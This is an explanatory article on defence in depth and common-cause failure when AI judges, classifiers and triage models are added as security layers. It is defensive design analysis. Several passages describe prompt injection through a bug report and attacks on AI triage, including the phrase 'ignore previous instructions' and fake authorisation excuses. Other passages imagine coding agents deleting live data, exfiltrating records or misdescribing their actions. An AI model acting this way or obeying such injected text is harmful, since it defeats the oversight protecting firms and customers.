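# Defence in depth and single points of failure when AI tools are added to a security architecture

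## What layered defence is and where AI tools enter it

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, or layers, arranged so that harm requires more than one of them to fail. A simple example is an office that locks its front door, gives each employee a password and keeps copies of its files in another building. A burglar who picks the lock still needs a password to use the computers, and if he smashes them, the office still has its copies. In computer security, a layer may be a filter, an access rule, a monitor or a backup. AI tools now do some of this work by detecting attacks, judging the actions of other AI systems, testing code and responding to incidents.

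A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone defeats or stops the whole system. Designers often create one by accident, because layers that look separate on a diagram can rely on the same power supply, password, supplier, data centre or AI model. Anything that two or more layers rely on is a shared dependency. When several components fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A firm can have a shared dependency for years before it suffers such a failure. According to the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, the usual causes in machinery include vibration, heat, contamination and poor maintenance, and they reduce the benefit of having spare components.

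### From castles to computers

A February 2000 brochure from the US Joint Staff introduced the idea to military computer users with the example of castles. An eleventh-century castle had a ditch, a fenced yard and a keep, but the fence and keep were both made of wood, so they shared a vulnerability to fire. Builders in the next century added a stone keep and an outer wall, then round towers from which defenders could fight back. By the thirteenth century they were adding a second wall, a wet ditch and a strong gatehouse.

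Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts his account in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* with the First World War. The French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that breaking the front line would not let an enemy through. Engineers at Hanford, the wartime plutonium works in Washington State, borrowed the military language for their reactors. Their "lines of defense" ran from trained operators and sealed fuel rods through shielding walls and backup cooling to a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. Wellock dates the first nuclear use of the term "defense in depth" to about 1958, but Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found the idea in an official accident study from 1957. They also found that the NRC and its predecessor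 had not defined the term consistently since then.

The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the developed nuclear version. It has five levels:

1. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control systems catch abnormal operation when it happens anyway.
3. Safety systems contain the accidents that the designers foresaw.
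4. Further measures limit a severe accident.
5. Emergency services outside the plant reduce the harm from a release.

The advisers called the independence of the levels a key element in preventing a failure at one level from spreading to the next. They named fires, floods and earthquakes as threats to that independence, because each can start an accident and disable the equipment for coping with it at the same time. Their remedy for fire includes physical distance between duplicate safety systems. For the few events where independent levels are not feasible, such as the sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, they relied instead on better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins.

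Computer scientists reached similar principles independently. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended separation of privilege, the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. A related principle, least common mechanism, is that designers should minimise the machinery that all users depend on.

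The US National Security Agency (NSA) later promoted defence in depth as a strategy for government networks. Its paper *Defense in Depth* starts from the premise that even the best security products have weaknesses, which an adversary will eventually find. The agency therefore advised putting several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each of which "must present unique obstacles". Its example was a firewall (a filter on network traffic) inside another firewall, which meets that condition only if the inner one does something the outer one does not. Neal Ziring of the NSA similarly said in a talk at the Naval Postgraduate School that three layers of encryption with the same vulnerabilities do not provide the benefit of three.

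Not all official definitions require the layers to be independent. The NRC's glossary entry, *Defense-in-depth*, calls for layers that are "independent and redundant". NIST is the US standards institute whose definitions many security teams follow. Its entry, *defense-in-depth*, refers to "variable barriers across multiple layers" but does not mention independence. An organisation could meet NIST's definition with layers that all depend on one supplier.

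### A firm with coding agents

A firm that takes hotel bookings online might use coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and take actions through tools such as a command line. These agents can change the firm's production systems, the live programs and databases that its customers use. This usually goes well, but an agent told to clear out old test data might delete the live bookings instead. An attacker might also hide an instruction in a customer's bug report, and the agent might carry it out when it reads the report. This attack is called prompt injection.

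Six layers protect the firm from lasting damage by the agents. Access permissions limit which systems an agent can reach, so it might have access to the booking system but not the payroll. A rule layer blocks certain commands, such as deleting a production database, using fixed, human-readable rules that run without an AI model. An AI judge, which is a language model, then allows or refuses each proposed action that passes the rules. A human reviewer approves the larger changes. Monitoring looks for signs of trouble in the live system, and backups let the firm restore what it has lost. These last two layers help only after a change takes effect, while the other four act before it. Monitoring and backups fit the NSA's advice that organisations should expect attacks to succeed sometimes and prepare to detect and recover from them.

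### The multiplication argument

The case for adding layers rests on a short calculation. A miss is a harmful case that a layer lets through, and the joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. Suppose the rule layer, the judge and the reviewer each miss 10% of harmful actions. Of 1,000 harmful actions, 100 get past the rules. If the judge misses 10% of those, 10 remain, and if the reviewer misses 10% of those, one gets through:

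joint miss rate = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The firm would have to cut a single layer's misses a hundredfold to reach the same figure. Three mediocre safeguards can apparently stop as much as one excellent one, and a fourth mediocre one would cut the misses by another factor of ten.

The second multiplication should use the judge's miss rate on the 100 actions that have already got past the rules, which may differ from its miss rate on harmful actions in general. The two rates are equal if the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure on a case doesn't change the probability that another fails on it. When layers fail together more often than chance would produce, their failures are correlated and the true joint miss rate is higher than the product. In the worst case, all three layers miss the same tenth of the attacks, and the joint miss rate stays at 10%.

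### Misses, false alarms, outages and takeovers

The calculation also covers only one of the ways a layer can fail. A layer can miss a harmful case, raise a false alarm by stopping a harmless one, go out of service, or fall under an attacker's control. An extra layer that reduces misses can make the other three problems worse.

Miss rates and false-alarm rates are shares of different totals, so they are easy to misjudge when compared directly. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* repeats figures that the AI company Anthropic published for its own AI judge. The judge missed 17% of a set of real actions in which an agent had overstepped its task, and it stopped 0.4% of ordinary traffic. If the same rates held at the booking firm, and its agents took 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, the judge would miss about two harmful actions a day and stop about forty harmless ones,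 so the staff would mostly see its false alarms.

False alarms also add up across layers. If any of three layers can stop an action, and each wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions independently of the others, together they stop 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The firm could instead require two of the three layers to flag an action before stopping it. That would cut false alarms to about 0.03% but raise the joint miss rate from 0.1% to 2.8%, because an attack would get through if any two layers missed it. Most of the benefit in the multiplication argument comes from letting any single layer stop an action, which also causes the extra false alarms.

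A layer's designers choose whether it fails open, letting everything through when it stops working, or fails closed, letting nothing through. An attacker who can crash a layer that fails open can get past it without having to fool it. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that keeps a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as one of them and observes that designers usually choose it to save on administration and support. Suppose each of the firm's three checks is down for 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If all three fail closed and their outages do not overlap, the agents can change nothing for about 26 hours a year. If they fail open, work carries on, but the joint miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1% whenever one check is down.

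Neither failing open nor failing closed is right everywhere. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred mechanisms that refuse by default, partly because a wrongly refused user complains, whereas a wrongly admitted one may go undetected. The IAEA advisers similarly wrote that having several elements of defence does not justify running a nuclear plant without one of them. But for a business that sells continuous service, failing closed can itself be a disaster. Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, had significant failures for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). The failed rollout of a machine learning classifier that detects bots triggered the failures, so a protective layer interrupted the traffic it was there to protect. Cloudflare has since arranged for its products to fall back on the last configuration known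 to work, which it calls "fail stale". Where that is impossible, it decides product by product whether to fail open or closed.

Takeover is the failure that designers most easily overlook, because it turns a safeguard into a way in. The damage depends on what the layer has the power to do. If an attacker gains control of a judge that can only refuse actions, the firm loses one veto and perhaps some working time. An attacker who controls a monitoring tool with administrator rights on every machine has those rights too.

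### Where AI now sits

An AI judge can replace an existing layer of defence instead of adding one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Users could avoid the prompts by switching off the checks or by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is safe but needs fresh configuration for each new capability. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a middle option, in which an AI classifier checks each action for destructive behaviour, such as mass file deletion, before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made this the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, with enterprise customers to follow. The classifier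 took the place of a person for users who had been reading every prompt, so their number of layers stayed the same, but it added a layer for users who had switched the prompts off.

AI can also enter a layer that still looks human or mechanical from outside. In the booking firm it has a part in all six:

| Layer | Where AI sits | What the layer shares with others |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | An AI assistant drafts the settings; no AI when they run | The administrator account that also controls the rules and backups |
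| Rule layer | An AI assistant drafts some rules; no AI when they run | The same administrator account |
| AI judge | The whole layer | The agents' model, and the agents' own description of each change |
| Human reviewer | An AI writes the summary that the reviewer reads | The judge's model, and the same description |
| Monitoring | An AI ranks the alerts | The model supplier, and the data centre of the live system |
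| Backups | An agent carries out the restoration | The model supplier, the data centre and the administrator account |

The worst entry in the table is the administrator account, which has nothing to do with AI. An attacker who steals it can widen the permissions, delete the rules and erase the backups. The data centre is nearly as bad, since one fire there could destroy the bookings and every copy of them. Both are old problems with well-known remedies, which are separate accounts for the first and an off-site copy for the second.

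The shared model is harder to assess because its effect depends on the kind of failure. If the supplier has an outage, the agents and the judge stop together, but the firm hardly needs a judge while no agent is acting, and customers can still book rooms. The outage becomes a problem if the live system breaks before it ends, because the firm then has no agent to restore the backups and no AI to sort the alerts. Sharing a model matters all the time for missed detections, because a kind of harmful change that the model fails to recognise could get past the judge and then look harmless in the summary that the reviewer reads.

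The agents' description of their own work is also a shared dependency, although no list of suppliers would include it. If the attacker's bug report led an agent to describe a deletion as routine maintenance, the judge and the reviewer would both start from that description. Only the permission and rule checks would be based on the command alone.

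## The case for adding AI as a further layer

Every safeguard lets some harmful actions through, and an added AI layer can catch some of them. Suppose the booking firm's existing layers together miss 20 harmful actions a year, and an AI judge would recognise only five of them. Even this poor judge would reduce the misses to 15. If the judge can only refuse actions, adding it cannot increase the number of misses, because the other layers still stop everything they stopped before. This is true even if the layers' failures are correlated, though correlation reduces the benefit, at worst to nothing. The argument assumes that the firm keeps its other layers and does not replace its human reviewer with the judge.

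AI can also catch harm that nobody can describe in a fixed rule. The firm's rules block the deletion of a production database, but an agent clearing out test data could do nearly as much damage by marking every live booking as cancelled. The firm cannot ban the command that does this, because the website runs it whenever a guest cancels. The command is harmful here only because nobody asked for those bookings to be cancelled, and a language model that reads both the task and the command might detect the problem.

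### The Swiss cheese model

This argument is usually illustrated with a comparison by James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. He likened an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Some holes are slips by the people doing the work, and others are weaknesses that designers or managers left long before. The holes open, close and move about, and an accident happens when they briefly line up. An AI layer adds another slice, which helps if some of its holes are in different places from those in the other slices.

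The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, also uses the Swiss cheese model. It compares AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. Its layers include a model trained to refuse harmful requests, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and controls outside the AI, such as limits on the materials for a biological attack. It favours several layers because users can still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. However, the report defines the layers as independent and acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well AI safeguards work across real uses. It therefore supports the principle of layering more than any particular estimate of its benefit.

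Reason's model was about accidents, in which the holes line up by bad luck, but an attacker can search for places where they line up. If the existing layers together miss 1% of attacks, someone who tries 100 unrelated attacks has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A further layer that cuts the miss rate to 0.1% would reduce that chance to about 10%, and the failed attempts would give the defenders more opportunities to notice the attacker.

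### Designing the layers path by path

A designer who simply buys more slices may put them all in front of the same threat. The usual way to avoid this is to work through the possible attacks one at a time:

1. List the attack paths, meaning the routes by which an attacker or a faulty agent could cause a harm that matters.
2. For each path, write down what would prevent the harm, detect it, limit the damage and help the firm recover.
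3. Look for empty spaces, and for paths where a single safeguard does all the work.
4. Fill the worst gaps and count again, treating safeguards that rely on the same component as one.

The table does this for two paths at the booking firm, using the firm's six existing layers. In one, an agent deletes live bookings by mistake. In the other, an attacker's bug report contains a hidden instruction to send customer records to an outside address.

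| Task | Agent deletes live bookings | Agent sends out customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Rule against deleting a production database; AI judge; human reviewer | AI judge |
| Detect | Monitoring of the number of bookings | Monitoring of outgoing traffic |
| Limit | Permissions keep the agent out of payroll | Permissions keep the agent out of payroll |
| Recover | Backups | Nothing |

The firm is fairly well protected against the deletion, but only the AI judge can prevent the theft. The rules would not stop it, because the agent would use ordinary commands to read records and contact websites. The human reviewer would not stop it either, because the reviewer approves large changes and copying records changes nothing. Before the firm had a judge, it had no way to prevent this theft, which is a very strong reason for adding AI. But the judge is now a single point of failure for preventing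 it.

The firm could fix that with a rule that lets agents connect only to approved addresses. It could also give agents invented customer records when they fix bugs, which would limit the damage if everything else failed. The space under "recover" will stay empty because no backup can retrieve a copied record, so the firm should spend more on the other three tasks.

The checklist in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) can help a firm find places for safeguards that are easy to overlook. It follows an agent through its work and suggests filtering what the agent reads, checking its plan against its constraints, restricting its actions with permissions and a sandbox, looking for anomalies afterwards, and keeping tamper-evident logs throughout. In the case of the theft, the firm has no safeguard at the first stage and could add one by screening bug reports before the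 agents see them.

### A worked calculation with four layers

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work out what each layer might be worth for an insurer's AI assistant, which answers staff questions from policy documents and claims notes. They describe four layers:

- The model layer is the assistant's own training and instructions.
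- The system layer has one classifier that checks each question and another that checks each answer.
- The application layer controls which documents each employee may retrieve.
- The architectural layer splits the assistant into two models. One reads untrusted documents but has no power to act, and passes a structured summary to the other, which can act but never sees the documents themselves.

Counting the two classifiers separately gives five steps. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeed after each step. In a direct injection, the user types an instruction meant to override the assistant's instructions. In a hidden injection, the instruction arrives in a document, as in the bug report.

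| Safeguards so far | Direct injection | Hidden injection | Unauthorised retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training and instructions | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Plus question classifier | 12% | 76% | 100% |
| Plus answer classifier | 6% | 42% | 100% |
| Plus document access control | 6% | 42% | 2% |
| Plus split into two models | 6% | 4.2% | 2% |

Each figure is the product of the layers' miss rates. For direct injection, the model misses 40%, the question classifier 30% and the answer classifier 50%, so the combined figure is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

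The question classifier reduces direct injections by 28 percentage points but hidden ones by only four, because it does not receive the documents. An AI layer can therefore be effective on one path and add almost nothing on another. The AI safeguards together stop no unauthorised retrieval, while an ordinary access rule stops 98% of it. The design procedure should identify paths like this one, which rely on a single safeguard.

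Darapaneni and colleagues chose these rates for illustration rather than measuring them. Their simulation agreed with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points, but this only confirms the arithmetic, since the simulation used the same rates. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, and they warn that layers built on the same family of models can fail together. It is a good guide to where the gaps are, but an insurer should not expect 4.2% in practice.

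### What AI has found that an ordinary tool missed

Some of the best measured evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs containing 63 planted flaws. According to DARPA's announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws.

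DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, which came second in the competition, defines this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. Repairing one flaw could take several submissions. Total spending was $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw patched, although the total includes the cost of different teams fixing the same flaws.

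In *SoK*, their analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs needed more structured inputs. The teams found 54 flaws, at least 20 of which the fuzzer missed. The fuzzer alone would have missed 29 flaws (46%), while the fuzzer and the seven AI systems together would have missed at most nine (14%).

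This gain is consistent with the case for AI, but it did not come from language models alone. The systems combined them with fuzzers and other conventional tools, and Zhang and colleagues found it difficult to attribute a success to any one technique. The winner, Team Atlanta, had deliberately included any technique that could contribute something unique, but it also won because its system kept running while those of its two closest rivals stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied the basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Newer models would probably find more flaws than those of mid-2025 did, but they would not by themselves prevent a system from stopping. A firm buying an AI layer should ask how often it fails as well as how much it detects.

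### False alarms and the limits of AI triage

One objection to adding layers is that each brings its own false alarms. If each layer independently stops 1% of harmless actions by mistake, three layers together stop about 3%, five stop 4.9% and ten stop 9.6%. These totals would be somewhat lower if the layers tended to stop the same harmless actions.

The bigger problem is that extra layers keep producing false alarms after they have run out of attacks to catch. Suppose again that the booking firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and that each layer misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones:

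| Layer | Extra attacks caught per day | Extra false alarms per day | False alarms per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 99 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 98 | 1,090 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 97 | 10,800 |

The fourth layer would catch one more attack about every 111 days, and in that time staff would deal with nearly 11,000 false alarms. It would also make the system more complicated. That might be worthwhile if the attack would expose every customer's records, but not if it would misprice one room. The first row shows the case of an AI layer on a path with no other safeguard, so the layer's placement matters a great deal.

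*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured example of the trade-off between catching more attacks and raising more false alarms. It tested alert triage, the work of deciding which security alerts to close and which to pass to a human analyst. GPT-4.1 investigated 1,247 replayed alerts from a simulated four-day attack, 225 of them related to the attack, using each of five common approaches. The best approach caught 134 of the 225 with, according to its reported scores, one false alarm. An analyst who looked at every alert flagged by any of the five would have caught 199, but with 143 false alarms. That seems worthwhile when 18% of alerts are real. If only one alert in 1,000 were real, the same rates would mean about 160 false alarms for every real one caught.

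Supporters of AI reply that it can do the triage as well, so that analysts see only the alerts that matter. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Language models that reviewed every alert cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three. They also closed so many real alerts that 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks, depending on the model, never reached an analyst.

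A triage model that closes alerts can increase the number of missed attacks because it can only remove detections. The argument that an extra layer cannot increase misses applies to a judge, which can only add refusals. In Canale's test, the detectors caught 53% of attacks, but at most 37% were still detected after the models had reviewed every alert. Accuracy scores can hide this loss. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 34 of 35 alerts correctly (97%), but its one error was to dismiss one of the five real attacks.

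AI triage works much better when it is designed to make alerts hard to dismiss. All five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, often because the model searched for related activity, found none and took that as evidence that the alert was harmless. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, and which requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. Using the same model, this system missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. However, nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, and the system missed all three from a different kind of scan.

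Canale limited the model with fixed rules instead. The riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it was at least 90% confident. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and none of the 127 detected attacks was lost. The model had still closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. In three new simulations, four of the 23 attacks that depended on the model's verdict were lost.

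Attackers can also write text to mislead the triage model. In Canale's tests, commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible excuses did, such as a note that the operations team had authorised an emergency fix. When the attacker could keep retrying, a small model with no fixed rules closed 56% of the targeted cases within eight attempts, not counting those it would have closed anyway. A stronger model, Gemini 4, closed 17% within four attempts.

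Security practitioners seem to see the danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 practitioners, participants said they worried less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they delegated more to language models. The booking firm could let AI sort and summarise all its alerts, but require a person to close any that might involve the theft of customer records, which it can detect only through monitoring.

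## The case that independence matters more than the number of layers

The estimate that 4.2% of hidden injections would get past the insurer's safeguards assumed that those safeguards fail independently. Some researchers in reliability engineering and AI safety think a firm should check that assumption before it buys another layer. In their view, two safeguards that fail on different attacks can protect a firm better than five that fail on the same ones. They accept that an extra layer usually helps, but they ask how many attacks it would catch that the existing layers miss.

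### Why some attacks get past every layer

The theory comes from work on software for critical tasks such as flight control. To guard against bugs, separate teams would each write a version of the same program, and the computer would take a majority vote of the results. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that they generally would not, even if the teams worked entirely apart, because some inputs are harder than others.

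The reasoning takes three steps, applied here to two AI judges that check the same actions:

1. Take one particular attack, x. The first judge misses it with probability a(x) and the second with probability b(x). If nothing else connects the judges, both miss this attack with probability a(x) × b(x).
2. The firm does not know which attack will come next, so it averages over all the attacks it might face, giving more weight to common ones. If E stands for this average, the joint miss rate is E[a × b].
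3. The multiplication argument uses E[a] × E[b] instead. By definition, the difference between the two is the covariance of a and b:

joint miss rate = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same pool of developers, which makes a(x) and b(x) equal. Their extra term is therefore the variance in difficulty across cases, which is never negative and is zero only if every case is equally hard. The more general version with a covariance comes from Littlewood and Miller (1989).

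Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the point with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If one condition is picked at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time, but they land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent coins. The gap is small because the chance of tails is similar under the two conditions.

It is much larger if a few cases are very hard. Suppose each judge misses 2% of ordinary attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% of difficult attacks, which make up the other 10%:

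one judge: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10, or 10%

two judges: 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068, or 6.8%

Multiplying the two overall miss rates would have given a joint miss rate of 1%. The second judge does so badly because most of the attacks that reach it are difficult ones, which make up only 10% of all attacks but 82% of those the first judge misses. The firm would need twelve such judges to get the joint miss rate below 1%.

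Based on the same figures, money is probably better spent on catching difficult attacks than ordinary ones. Halving each judge's misses on difficult attacks would cut the joint miss rate from 6.76% to 1.7%, while eliminating their misses on ordinary attacks would cut it only to 6.72%.

Voting works even less well. If the firm stops an action only when at least two of three judges flag it, the panel misses 9.3% of attacks, hardly fewer than one judge alone. A majority vote of five judges misses more, 9.6%. Most judges are wrong about a difficult attack, so a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found that adding programs to a vote can increase failures in this way if more than half of all programs would fail on some inputs.

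Multiplying failure probabilities is most misleading when failures are rare. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) gave a small invented example in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, but multiplication predicts about 0.003%, which is roughly a hundred times too low. These results are averages over all the programs developers might have written, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that engineers have to measure the dependence between two programs and cannot assume the programs fail independently.

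*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applied the same equation to a pair of intrusion detectors. It argued that probability still makes sense when attacks are not random, because the defender does not know what the attacker will do next. But attackers can change the mix of attacks. If they learned to send only the difficult ones, each judge in the example would miss 82% and the pair would miss 67%. Every attack would then be equally hard, so the judges would fail independently. The firm would still be much worse off, which shows that independence is valuable only if the individual layers are reasonably good.

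### Failures with a single shared cause

Variation in difficulty can make layers fail together even if they share no component. For layers that do share something, engineers often use a simpler model based on the beta factor, the proportion of a component's failures whose cause affects all the similar components at once.

Suppose three AI layers each miss 10% of attacks, and that 2% of attacks defeat all three because of a flaw in the model they share. The beta factor is 2/10, or 0.2. Each layer also misses 8.2% of the remaining attacks, and these misses are independent:

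joint miss rate = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ = 0.0205, or about 2.05%

Almost all of this comes from the shared flaw. The table compares the result with the earlier example and with full independence. A single layer misses 10% in every column.

| Layers | Independent failures | Some attacks hard for every layer | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 2.05% |
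| 4 | 0.01% | 4.5% | 2.00% |

A fourth layer with the same flaw would reduce the joint miss rate by only 0.05 percentage points, and adding more such layers could never bring it below 2%. If the firm instead fixed the flaw for half of the attacks that exploit it, the joint miss rate would fall to about 1.05%.

The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reports that most of the then-recent nuclear risk assessments had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the risk of reactor core damage. The guide suggests a beta factor of 0.1 as a presumably cautious value for deciding which components need closer study. That value is meant for pumps, valves and similar equipment, so it is a poor guide to AI judges. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor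 method to software in digital control systems.

The IAEA guide also separates the cause of a failure from the coupling that spreads it. Damp might stop a pump by getting into its control cabinet, but it stops two pumps only if both cabinets are badly sealed and stand in similarly damp places. Engineers can prevent the failure by sealing the cabinets, or stop one cause from disabling both pumps by making the pumps and their surroundings less alike. For the booking firm, the equivalents would be training the shared model to resist a certain kind of injected text and using a different model for one of the layers. The guide warns that equipment of different designs can still contain identical parts. Two security products with different names might likewise run on the same model.

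The beta factor is a crude measure because it treats a shared cause as defeating every layer or none, so it can't represent a flaw that affects the judge and the monitoring but not the reviewer. Still, a firm can use it to see quickly whether to add a layer or deal with something its layers share.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller asked what happens when designers deliberately use different methods instead of hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes. Two methods can find different cases difficult, so the covariance between their difficulties can be negative, and the pair can then fail together less often than independent layers would.

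Suppose half of all attacks rely on a persuasive excuse for an unusual command, and half use ordinary commands to do harm. An AI judge misses 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second, while a rule layer misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second. Each misses 10% overall. Together they miss 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of either kind, which is about a third of the 1% expected from independent layers. Two AI judges with the same miss rates as the first would together miss 1.64% of all attacks.

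A weaker layer can be the better addition. The judge that misses 2% of ordinary attacks and 82% of difficult ones could be paired with a check that misses 20% of both. The check misses twice as many attacks overall, but the pair misses only 2%, compared with 6.8% for two copies of the judge. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that the two best intrusion detectors do not necessarily make the best pair. A very different check could still be worse than a second copy of the judge if it were poor enough, which in this example means missing more than 68% of attacks.

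How far designers can exploit negative covariance in practice is uncertain. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application, so they thought it might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They were more confident that, if the individual reliabilities stay the same, designers can expect a pair built by different methods to do better than a pair built by one. But with two-out-of-three voting, using three different methods can do worse than using one.

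Littlewood and Strigini distinguished three ways of making layers less alike. Separation keeps them away from common causes of failure, for example by putting them in different buildings. Forced diversity makes their designs different. Tailored diversity also makes each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Their example of separation was the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. The servers are spread around the world, so one fire cannot destroy them all, but distance would not protect them from a back door in software they all used.

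A firm that wants to tailor its layers needs miss rates for each type of attack. It can also use these to calculate an upper limit on the joint miss rate without assuming independence, because two layers together cannot miss more attacks of any type than the better layer misses alone. For the judge and the weaker check, the limit is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 3.8%. For two of the judges, it is 10%, so the firm could not be sure the second added anything. In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini complained that tests of intrusion detectors often reported only averages, which are no use for this calculation.

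### What AI layers can share

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies this theory to firms that use AI to write software, protect it and test it for flaws. The concern is that a model may miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make. If a coding agent treats an insecure way of checking passwords as normal, a reviewer based on the same model may accept it, and a tester based on that model may never try to break it. This would add to the covariance that already exists because some code is hard for everyone.

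Ghanem lists six things that two AI roles can share. The table adds an example of each from the booking firm.

| What the roles share | How it can make them fail together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learn the same idea of normal code, or the same material planted by an attacker | The agent and the judge both learned an insecure way to store passwords from public code |
| Model lineage | Inputs designed to fool one model often fool its relatives | The firm's judge is a smaller model trained to imitate the agents' model |
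| Training procedure and supplier | Models acquire the same habits and may favour work like their own | The judge is too lenient towards code in its own style |
| Tools and context | One injected instruction or wrong setting reaches both | The agent and the judge both read the attacker's bug report |
| Method of checking | Two trained models can share blind spots that a conventional test would not have | An AI reviews AI-written code, and no ordinary scanner runs |
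| Standard they check against | An error in the specification passes every check | The specification never says who may see guests' passport numbers |

Organisations have traditionally tried to make checks independent by giving them to different people. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems, requires an independent verifier to be separate from the developer technically, managerially and financially. The booking firm could hire an outside company that meets all three conditions but reviews code with the same model that wrote it.

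Choosing a model from another supplier only partly solves the problem. It changes the training procedure and usually the lineage, but suppliers train on much of the same public text and code, and some models are copies or descendants of others. Both models may also work from the same bug report and the same faulty specification. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a particular pair of roles, which a firm should measure, and remeasure whenever either model changes. A judge could be fairly independent of one coding agent and strongly correlated with another.

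Ghanem's main claim, that AI systems used for building, defending and testing fail together because of what they share, is still a hypothesis. Experiments have found correlated errors in AI-written programs and in models judging other models, but none has measured all three roles at once. The list is still useful because a firm can check most of it without running an experiment. The booking firm could fix the shared bug report, one of its easiest problems to fix, by giving the judge only the original task and the proposed command.

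### Alignment techniques that share weaknesses

The same question arises inside a single AI system. Developers use alignment techniques to train or adjust a model so that it does not cause harm, and some describe these techniques as layers of defence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail.

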